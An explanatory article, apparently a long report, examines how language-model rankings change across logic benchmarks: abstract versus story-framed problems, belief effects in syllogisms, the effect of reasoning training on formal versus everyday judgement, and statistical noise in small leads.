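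Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues contrast Ilić and Gignac's single general factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found earlier: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

A model's rank can also change between tasks. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) tested 21 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered a question, argued for a contradictory answer and then reconciled the two. On first answers, o3-mini ranked second on GSM8K and eighth on MMLU. After this process, Llama 3.3 70B ranked third on GSM8K, with 89.5%, and fourteenth on MMLU, with 58.3%.

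The shift in o3-mini's rank is smaller than it looks because Abbasloo counts scores within half a point as ties and doesn't skip places after a tie, and 19 of the 21 models scored between 93.3% and 97.1% on GSM8K. With ordinary ranking, o3-mini was joint tenth on GSM8K and fifteenth on MMLU. Across all 21 models, rho between the two benchmarks was 0.82 for first answers.

After the challenge, rho falls to 0.55, which is better evidence of differences between tasks. But the challenge was not equally hard on every task. Llama's opposing answer differed from its first answer on 81% of MMLU questions and only 52% of GSM8K questions, so on GSM8K there was often no disagreement to resolve.

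Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard and preferred one that combines a general factor with a specific factor for each benchmark. Ranking the models by the general factor alone gave an order close to the leaderboard's, with a rho of 0.86. But only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of the models in the bottom 1%.

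## Does putting the same logic problem in a real-life setting change which model does better?

A real-life setting sometimes changes which model does better. In a 2026 test built from puzzle games, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when the games used plain symbols, and Claude 4.5 did best when the same games were about things like patients or factories. The four models below them kept their order. Among models from 2024, the effect was much larger, and a small model could beat GPT-4o on logic problems told as stories.

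### One problem in two forms

The Hong Kong test used different questions for basic logic and contextual reasoning, so a model's two scores could differ for many reasons. A controlled comparison keeps the logic and the answer the same and changes only the presentation, with meaningless symbols in one version and a story in the other.

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Logic*, built a benchmark of this kind, ContextHub. One of its abstract problems has the rule

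$$(\text{vxkgr or caunc}) \rightarrow \text{ybyz}$$

where the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The model learns that ybyz is false and has to give the value of caunc. If caunc were true, ybyz would be true as well, so caunc must be false.

In the story version, the rule is that land that has gone through significant uplift or powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains. The model is told that an area has no such mountains and has to say whether powerful erosion has shaped it. The rule implies that it hasn't, but real erosion often wears mountains down, so knowing some geography could lead a model to the wrong answer.

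Hua and colleagues used a program to generate logical structures at four levels of difficulty, with longer chains of inference at harder levels. Claude 3 Opus then turned each structure into stories in eleven subject areas, such as religion, health and technology. For the abstract version, a simple rule filled the structures with random strings of letters. The researchers left out history because models could answer history questions from known facts. They report 18,240 items, but 256 structures with five items in each of twelve versions would make 15,360.

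Five annotators checked samples of the stories. In the final sample, all the stories at the first three levels and 96% at the hardest level followed their logical structure. Badly written stories therefore can't explain the large differences in the results.

### Large drops among older models

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added the Llama 3.1 models in the final version of *Disentangling Logic*. The table shows deduction scores at the third level of difficulty. Each problem's answer is true, false or undetermined, and the score is the average of a model's accuracy on these three kinds of problem, so guessing gives about 33 out of 100. The story column is the mean of the scores for the nine subject areas in the published table. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

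| Model | Place on abstract problems (score) | Place on stories (score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 (91.7) | 5 (53.6) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 (91.0) | 1 (60.0) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 (74.7) | 2 (57.6) |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 4 (71.2) | 3 (57.3) |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 5 (60.4) | 6 (52.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 (51.5) | 4 (55.7) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7 (43.9) | 7 (47.3) |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8 (25.4) | 8 (33.4) |

The rank correlation (rho) between the models' order on the abstract problems and their order on the story versions is 0.71. GPT-4o lost 38 points when the problems became stories, while Llama 3.1 8B gained four points and beat GPT-4o in eight of the nine subjects. Hua and colleagues conclude that stronger models do relatively better on abstract logic and that smaller ones rely on cues from the context. The smallest model's scores are weak evidence for this because they are no better than guessing.

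GPT-4o led or tied for the lead on the abstract problems at all four difficulty levels, but Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average than GPT-4o on the story problems at every level. Qwen1.5 7B had the highest story average at the hardest level.

The top six story scores are within eight points of one another, so their exact order matters less than GPT-4o's loss of a 40-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B. All these models are far behind current ones, so the scores show how large the effect can be but not its current size.

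Hua and colleagues also trained several models further on 1,280 problems, either all abstract or all set in stories. Models trained on abstract problems got better at those but did poorly on stories. Training on stories generally improved performance on both types, although it helped much less at the hardest level.

### Smaller drops among newer models

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests models on games in which they have to find something hidden by asking questions. In a very simple game, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether the number is odd or greater than 2 before it answers. Other games hide sequences, trees or networks. There are 474 games with five difficulty levels each, or 2,370 versions in all.

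AI models then rewrote the rules in real-life settings from education, healthcare, transport, manufacturing and law. For example, points in a network might become patients who have been in contact. The hidden problem and its solution stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of games each model solved, averaged over the five levels. Drops were calculated before rounding.

| Model | Plain games | Games with a setting | Drop |
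|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **74.2** | 69.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6 | **71.3** | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7 | 43.3 | 0.4 |

All six models did worse on average when the games had a real-life setting, but only the top two, Gemini and Claude, swapped places. Gemini led by about 14 of the 2,370 plain games, which could easily be chance, and Claude led by about 51 on the rewritten games. The two were therefore roughly level on the plain games, and adding a setting lowered Claude's score less.

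Changing just one pair of words in a problem can change how models rank. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call for tests of whether a model applies the same rule reliably however the problem is presented. They tried this on the very simple rule that if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Dan, then Amy is in front of Dan.

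Each problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people through randomly ordered statements about neighbours. The model answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A rewritten version turns some statements around ("Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list again. Jiang and Zhai also replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". Each score below is the percentage of 1,800 questions answered correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

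| Model | Front/behind | Front/behind, rewritten | Left/right | Left/right, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **94.1** | 87.1 | 80.4 | **90.0** |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | **89.8** | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | **86.2** | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

All four versions of the problem use the same rule, but three different models each rank first on at least one version. Changing "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" moved GPT-4.1 from second place to fourth, partly because it answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions when "yes" was correct for only half. Rewriting the left/right statements returned all six models to their front/behind ranking.

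A model's average accuracy can also mask how often rewording a question changes its answer. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original front/behind questions correctly, but got both the original and the rewritten version right in 56.8% of pairs.

### How familiar content helps

Familiar content can give clues to the answer. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four models 500 family puzzles in two forms. In the ordinary form of one puzzle, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is Eric's parent, and the model has to name Julia's relationship to Eric. The other form replaces "siblings" with "wug" and "parent" with "nuk" and defines both words, so the answer is still "aunt."

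| Model | Correct with ordinary words | Correct with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% |

All four models did better with ordinary words than with invented ones, and their order didn't change. But the top three were 23 points apart with invented words and within two points of one another with ordinary words, so a leaderboard that used only the ordinary version would show them as nearly equal. Pashby cautions against ranking the models on these scores because the instructions and marking weren't the same for all four. Qwen3.8-27B also lost many marks by using words that weren't on the list of accepted answers.

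In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), both people and language models did worse on a task about personal relationships when the problems changed from English to an abstract form. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74% for people and from 95.1% to 79.7% for language models.

These results seem to contradict ContextHub, where the strongest models did far better on the abstract version. The difference probably comes from what "abstract" means in each test. ContextHub's abstract problems show the logical structure in symbols, with an "or" and an arrow, while its stories require the model to work out that structure from prose. The abstract family puzzles use invented words, so the model has to look up each definition before it can combine the facts. The ordinary version doesn't need this step, and it uses connections a model has seen many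 times, such as "the sister of a parent is an aunt."

Invented words don't always lower accuracy much. Jiang and Zhai found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% on comparisons such as "more zorbic than". It scored only 54.6%, close to chance, on the rewritten statements with invented directions such as "vorpward of", even though the prompt explained which direction was the opposite. The familiar pattern "more ... than" may have helped it recognise an ordering. In an older test of 24 models, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, 2025) renamed triangles and squares "marmals" and "wusps". Accuracy tended to fall a little, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for most models.

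### How it hurts

Real-life content most obviously hurts reasoning when it conflicts with the logic. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Psychologists have long known that people tend to judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several studies that found the same tendency in language models.

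Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared those where belief and logic agree with those where they conflict. Twelve models did better when the two agreed. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% when they agreed and 53.6% when they conflicted, while Qwen3-Next Instruct scored 75.5% and 83.4%, so their order reversed. The same six models were the top six on both sets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 99% on each.

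However, the swaps may come from a habit of answering "invalid" rather than from belief. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" syllogisms are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second, regardless of content. Llama 3.3 70B accepted fewer than half of the valid syllogisms, which fits this explanation. As with GPT-4.1's "yes" answers, a habit of giving one answer can look like a difference in reasoning.

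According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the research contest SemEval-2026 Task 11 uses 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The contest's ranking score rewards both accuracy and a low content effect, which measures how far believability influences a system's answers. A model can therefore rank below a slightly less accurate one if believability influences its answers more.

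A story can also lower accuracy without contradicting anything, by adding text that hides the logical structure. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), accuracy fell by about 25 points when the puzzles were written as detective, spy or heist stories instead of plain templates. Detective stories were the hardest, possibly because their wording is more indirect.

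Fan and colleagues tested distraction separately by adding irrelevant sentences to the rules of their games and meaningless fragments to the replies. GPT-5.4 fell from 49.2% to 42.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell only from 45.5% to 44.2% and moved ahead. GPT-5.4 had lost only about two points when the games had a real-life setting, so sensitivity to one kind of context doesn't predict sensitivity to another. Leaving a full record of an earlier game in the conversation didn't hurt the performance of any of the four models they tested.

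### When the effect changes the order

Two models swap places only if the real-life setting makes the leader's score fall, relative to its rival's, by more than the original gap. This happened with two pairs of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude 4.5 by 0.6 points on the plain games, but its score dropped 2.7 points more than Claude's in the real-life setting. GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 8B by 40.2 points, but it lost 38.1 points while Llama gained 4.2, a relative change of 42.3 points.

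A large average drop in scores is a poor sign that the ranking of models has changed. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in three benchmarks and retested 23 models. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points, but 19 of the models lost between 7 and about 10 points, and tau between the old and new rankings was 0.98. On AMEGA, a test of medical advice scored out of 50, the average drop was only 1.25 points, but tau was 0.89, which means about 14 of the 253 pairs of models swapped order.

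Some of those synonyms changed more than the wording. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, became "ladder of necessities". A model could lose marks because it knew the usual term.

Letting models reason before they answer can remove much of the effect. The models in Jiang and Zhai's table had little or no time to do so. When GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to high effort, its accuracy on lines of up to 1,024 people rose from 77.1% to 99.9% on the original front/behind statements and from 82.6% to 99.4% on the rewritten ones. In a separate test with lines of 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94% on the original statements but only 65% on the rewritten ones, though that test also rewrote the statements differently.

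Pashby found something similar. With up to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.6% with ordinary words and 84.8% with invented ones. Changing the wording hadn't changed the ranking, but allowing more reasoning moved Gemma 4 31B ahead of Qwen3.8-Max in both forms.

### What the Hong Kong tasks add

These experiments explain little of the Hong Kong result. They keep the logic fixed and change only its presentation, and "contextualized" means that the problem has a story around it. The Hong Kong contextual tasks also require knowledge and judgement. For example, a model planning a vaccine campaign has to decide what matters most, and the task has no underlying logical formula.

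The Hong Kong basic logic questions aren't abstract either. The seminar puzzle is a story about teachers, so it is closer to ContextHub's story version than to its symbolic one. A high score in basic logic doesn't show that a model is good with symbols, or that it would lose points when a problem is put in a real-life setting.

The drops also differ in size. The six models in Fan and colleagues' games scored between 0.4 and 6.9 points lower in the real-life settings. In the Hong Kong evaluation, o3 scored 24 points lower on decision-making than on basic logic but only two points lower on discipline-based reasoning, so it struggled with particular tasks rather than with context in general. A controlled version of the vaccine question would be hard to write, because the method needs one correct answer that stays the same when the wording changes.

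## Does training a model to reason help formal logic and everyday judgement equally?

Training a model to write out a long chain of steps before answering usually helps with mathematics and strict logic, but its effect on everyday judgement ranges from a modest gain to a large loss. In the Hong Kong test, reasoning models beat general-purpose models from the same company by an average of 10 points on discipline-based questions, but scored 2 points lower on decisions.

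The imbalance appeared before reasoning models, when researchers got a similar effect by asking ordinary models to work step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) sorted test questions into five types and found that most of the improvement came in two of them, mathematical and symbolic reasoning. The other three were common sense, knowledge and "soft reasoning", which covers everyday-language questions that need more than a simple inference.

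### Eight pairs of models in the Hong Kong test

In its August 2025 press release, HKU said the gap between reasoning and general-purpose models was relatively small in basic logic and more visible in contextual reasoning. The published scores support only part of this. Eight companies had both a reasoning model and a close general-purpose counterpart in the test. The table shows how many points higher or lower the reasoning model scored than its counterpart.

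| Reasoning model and counterpart | Basic logic | Discipline | Decisions | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking and non-thinking | -1 | +11 | +2 | +6 |
| Qwen 3, thinking and non-thinking | +3 | +10 | -1 | +2 |
| Grok 3, thinking and non-thinking | +6 | +19 | +2 | +5 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking and non-thinking | 0 | -1 | +2 | +1 |
| Hunyuan-T1 and Hunyuan-TurboS | +7 | +16 | +1 | +3 |
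| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | +6 | +12 | -6 | +3 |
| Ernie X1-Turbo and Ernie 4.5-Turbo | +14 | +9 | -1 | +2 |
| SenseChat V6 (Thinking) and V6 Pro | +3 | +5 | -16 | -3 |
| **Mean** | **+4.8** | **+10.1** | **-2.1** | **+2.4** |

The reasoning model did better in contextual reasoning in seven of the eight pairs, as the lab reported. But the average gain was twice as large in basic logic, which improved more than contextual reasoning in six pairs.

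The contextual gain comes almost entirely from discipline-based questions, which include the geometry problem. The mean gain is 1.4 points in common sense and 0.8 in moral reasoning. Common-sense scores had little room to improve because seven of the eight general-purpose models already scored 95 or more. SenseChat accounts for most of the average loss on decisions, where the median change is zero.

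The models in each of the first four pairs share a name, while those in the other four are separate products that may differ in size, age and training data as well as in reasoning training. In the pairs that share a name, the mean gain was 3.5 points in contextual reasoning and 2.0 in basic logic, which fits the lab's description. In the other pairs, it was 1.3 points in contextual reasoning and 7.5 in basic logic. Only the gain on discipline-based questions was about the same in both groups, at roughly 10 points.

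Reasoning models do much worse on decision questions when the pairs are less closely matched. Step R1-V-Mini scored 45 points lower than Step 2 on these questions, and Kimi-k1.5 scored 37 points lower than Kimi, though both reasoning models did at least 17 points better on discipline-based questions. A "mini" model is a poor match for a full-sized one, so these losses can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. The average for decisions therefore depends heavily on which pairs count as a fair comparison.

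Comparing all the models doesn't support the lab's statement either. With the models grouped by name and the two unified systems excluded, the reasoning models averaged 3 to 4 points more than the others in basic logic and 0 to 2 points more in contextual reasoning, depending on which group includes the two Gemini 2.5 models.

In the October follow-up, HKU reported that thinking modes generally did better on harder problems from olympiad mathematics. The same eight pairs gained an average of 4 points, but the gains were uneven and followed a different pattern from those in basic logic. Claude 4 Opus, which had gained nothing from thinking in basic logic, gained 12 points. Ernie X1-Turbo, which had the largest gain in basic logic, scored 7 points lower than Ernie 4.5-Turbo.

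### o3, GPT-4o and GPT-5's automatic mode

OpenAI's models show the contrast between the two kinds of task most clearly:

| Model | Basic logic | Common sense | Discipline | Decisions | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 97 | 90 | 95 | 73 | 80 |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 87 | 98 | 65 | 87 | 78 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 94 | 88 | 98 | 88 | 83 |

o3 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o on discipline-based questions but 14 points lower on decisions. Because each sub-task counts for an eighth of the composite, the first gap raised o3's total by 3.75 points relative to GPT-4o's, and the second lowered it by 1.75. Someone who wanted help with planning under uncertainty would have had reason to prefer GPT-4o, although it ranked 13 places lower overall.

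GPT-5 (Auto) did well on both formal logic and everyday judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI presents the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3.

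In common sense, GPT-5 scored 10 points below GPT-4o. A good router might produce GPT-5's scores by sending geometry to the reasoning model and vaccine planning to the fast one. This is a guess, because the lab didn't publish which model answered each question, and both of GPT-5's models were new.

蒋 and colleagues noted that the router sent some harder questions to the fast model. This probably explains part of why the automatic version scored 26 points below GPT-5 (Thinking) on the October olympiad problems.

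OpenAI said it was continuously training the router on signals such as users switching models, so a benchmark score for an automatic mode can go out of date without a new model. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, who got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

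### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Comparing a model "with" and "without" reasoning can mean comparing more reasoning with less, because many models still reason in the "without" version. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which has a switch for its thinking mode, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model scored 63% with thinking on and 24% with it off, but with thinking off it still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer, compared with 11,394 with thinking on.

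Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. Each model answered the same questions in three ways:

- with chain-of-thought, where the prompt asked it to think step by step
- with a requested answer, where the prompt asked for the final answer alone
- with a forced answer, where the researchers wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens

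A model's gain is its accuracy with chain-of-thought minus its accuracy with one of the two kinds of direct answer. The 29 open-weight models in the main group often wrote more than the bare answer requested. On competition mathematics, 43% of their answers to this request ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of those contained real reasoning steps.

On the questions where models wrote long answers, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought. A model that reasons without being asked therefore seems to benefit less from reasoning.

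When Ariel and colleagues switched from requested to forced answers, the model with the larger gain changed in 20% of pairs on school mathematics, 21% on competition mathematics and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Changing only the layout and wording of the prompt reversed the order in 4% to 8% of pairs. These percentages refer to rankings by gain, not by accuracy.

The effect was large even for the most accurate model they tested, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. It gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics compared with its requested answers, but 16.0 compared with its forced ones. Ariel and colleagues estimate the smaller gain from the larger one with a simple formula:

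$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1-w) \times \text{gain over forced answers}$$

where $w$ is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, $w$ was 0.79, so the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The formula worked well in mathematics but not on HotpotQA, which asks factual questions about Wikipedia passages. Answers there are often long names, so length was a poor sign of reasoning.

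Cutting a model short to force an answer can disturb it in other ways, and a team that will ask its models for bare answers should measure them that way. But the problem affects the Hong Kong pairs too, because the lab's report describes no limit on how much a general-purpose model could write. Some of these models may have worked through the logic and geometry questions step by step, which would make the measured gains from reasoning training too small on those questions. The distortion would be smaller on common sense questions, where reasoning probably adds less. If so, the real difference in gains between formal and everyday tasks is larger than the scores show.

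### Training on mathematics alone

Controlled training experiments avoid the problem of unmatched pairs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on 48,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They then tested both on other tasks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma 3 12B before | Gemma 3 12B after |
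|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After being trained to reason, Qwen and Gemma both improved at mathematics, but Qwen also improved at common sense and planning while Gemma got worse at them. Both models became worse at following instructions. Before the training, Gemma led on all four benchmarks. Afterwards, Qwen led clearly on mathematics and narrowly on planning, while Gemma still led on common sense and instruction following.

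Part of this may be because the Qwen model had only its basic training, while the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions. On MC-TACO, Cheng and colleagues measured which answer each model assigned a higher probability instead of having it write a response, so the changes there don't come from longer reasoning.

They suggest that this kind of training mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, on 240 questions, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three methods, including binary search, while the trained model used binary search every time. Such a preference helps on other tasks where the favoured strategies work and hurts on tasks that need different ones.

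Training on mathematics doesn't automatically improve formal logic. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a smaller Qwen model gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when the training included that kind of problem.

### Where logic and ordinary talk disagree

Some inferences are correct in classical logic but sound absurd. Classical logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, which is called a vacuous truth. So the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 implies that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside.

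The reverse also happens. Someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" will conclude that cake is allowed. This doesn't follow in the standard logic of permission, where the sentence is true even if only fruit is allowed.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) used inferences like these to test four reasoning models and three general-purpose ones. They wrote or collected a few examples of each of ten patterns, and Gemini 3 Flash generated more. Annotators with expertise in logic then chose 20 items per pattern, 200 in total. For each item, a model had to answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" when asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

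Logic and ordinary judgement agree on 80 of the items, and all four reasoning models got all of these right. Logic and judgement disagree on the other 120, of which 40 are inferences that are valid but odd and 80 are natural but not valid. The table shows how often each model gave the everyday answer on these 120. The general-purpose models were prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Valid but odd | Natural but not valid |
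|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| *General-purpose models* | | |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0% | 92.9% |

The two Olmo models are the best comparison, because their developer trained both from the same base model. The reasoning version gave the everyday answer less often on both kinds of item. Ozeki and colleagues also describe the Qwen models as a matched pair, but give the reasoning model's size as 80 billion parameters in some places and 30 billion in others.

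Llama agreed with ordinary speakers most often on the natural inferences, but it rejected only 80.8% of the inferences that both formal logic and everyday judgement reject, such as concluding from "it is raining" that it is raining and cold. Some of its agreement with speakers may therefore come from a general tendency to say yes.

Writing out steps seems to push models towards textbook logic even without special training. The general-purpose models accepted the cake inference and similar ones 95% of the time when they answered directly, and 80% of the time with step-by-step prompting. The reasoning models accepted them 36% of the time. But step-by-step prompting had the opposite effect on Ross's paradox, where textbook rules allow the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". It raised the general-purpose models' rejection of that inference from 3% to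 50%.

Ozeki and colleagues measure each model's formalist bias as the share of the 120 disputed items on which it gives the formal answer, minus the share on which it gives the everyday one. For gpt-oss-120b this is 0.84 - 0.09, or 0.75. The reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.75, and the general-purpose models between -0.41 and -0.12.

Instructions can change this default, though not equally in both directions. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, every model except Llama scored above 0.8. When it asked what people would naturally infer, the two gpt-oss models reached only about zero. Olmo Think moved from 0.36 to -0.50, further than the general-purpose Olmo, which reached -0.37. Olmo Think could clearly recognise the everyday reading but didn't use it unless asked.

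The Keio test covers a narrow kind of everyday reasoning, working out what follows from a sentence as people normally understand it. Its results are weak evidence of how well a model can plan a vaccine campaign or weigh a moral choice, so they can't explain o3's low score on decisions.

### Is following formal logic an error?

Whether the reasoning models were wrong depends on the pattern, but for vacuous truths they probably were. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) point out that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject the textbook "if" as an account of the ordinary word. One of their examples is "No student will fail if she studies hard". In textbook logic, denying "if she studies hard, she will fail" amounts to saying that she will study hard and won't fail. The sentence would therefore imply that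 every student will study hard, which it doesn't. On this view, reasoning by the textbook rule can be a logical mistake, and the reasoning models made it on nearly all 20 items.

The patterns about obligation and permission are less clear. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats both Ross's paradox and the cake inference as known conflicts between the standard logic of obligation and human judgement. Logicians have proposed several accounts of the cake inference, but Ozeki and colleagues say there is no consensus on any of them. A model that rejects the inference is following one formal system, but an assistant that did so would be of little help to a user asking whether they can have cake.

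For another 20 items, the formal answer is easy to defend. "It might be raining" suggests that it might not be, but a speaker can take the suggestion back, as in "It might be raining; in fact, it must be." Linguists usually call this an implicature, which listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words and which isn't part of the sentence's meaning. The prompt asked whether the conclusion follows from the statement, so a careful person could reasonably answer no. The reasoning models gave the everyday answer on only 2.5% of these "might" items, and Ozeki and colleagues count the rest against the models.

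They chose everyday acceptability as their main standard, and this choice determines the ranking. The table below shows each model's overall agreement, recalculated from their published figures, first with the everyday answers counted as correct and then with the formal ones.

| Model | Everyday standard | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 74.5% | 58.3% |
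| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 67.7% | 60.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 58.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 56.5% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.3% | 90.3% |

The two rankings are exact opposites, with a rank correlation of -1, largely because of how the test is designed. Disputed items, where an answer that is right by one standard is wrong by the other, make up 60% of the total, and the models differ little on the rest. Collections with fewer disputed items would show a smaller effect, and in most logic benchmarks the two standards probably agree on nearly every question.

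The everyday labels also need checking. They come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared them with the judgements of many ordinary people. Holliday and colleagues likewise relied on expert claims.

The syllogism contest at SemEval-2026 gives credit for ignoring whether a conclusion is believable, but other tests reward attention to content. In one of the Keio items, the general-purpose Qwen model declined to conclude from "you ought to recycle the bottle" that you ought to recycle it or burn it at home, partly because burning plastic is harmful. Ozeki and colleagues count this as a good answer, but in a test of pure logical form it would count as letting content interfere with reasoning.

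## How large must a lead be before it means more than chance?

On a test of 200 questions, two models that score around 95% must differ by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a two-point gap, the test would need roughly 900 questions. Many leads at the top of leaderboards are smaller, so chance may be the reason first place changes from one reasoning task to the next.

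### Four sources of chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample might have suited another model. A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Graders may disagree about an answer. Rounding to whole points can change each score by up to half a point, so a published lead of one point may be anything from almost zero to almost two.

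*HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, tested seven models three times each. On the 195 problems of its Base set, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.1 for Grok 4.6. Grok averaged 52.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51.8%, so another run could easily have reversed their order. On 100 harder problems, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.6% to 13.7%, a gap smaller than the 5.9-point standard deviation of Sol's runs.

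According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026), rephrasing a prompt, switching the AI judge or changing the randomness setting can flip a ranking. Standard error bars leave out these effects. Adding questions makes the problem worse because it mainly reduces the error from the choice of questions, so the bars get narrower while the judge's bias stays the same size.

The choice of questions matters only to readers who want to apply a score to other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. Someone choosing a model for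 their own work needs generalized accuracy.

### How many questions a lead needs

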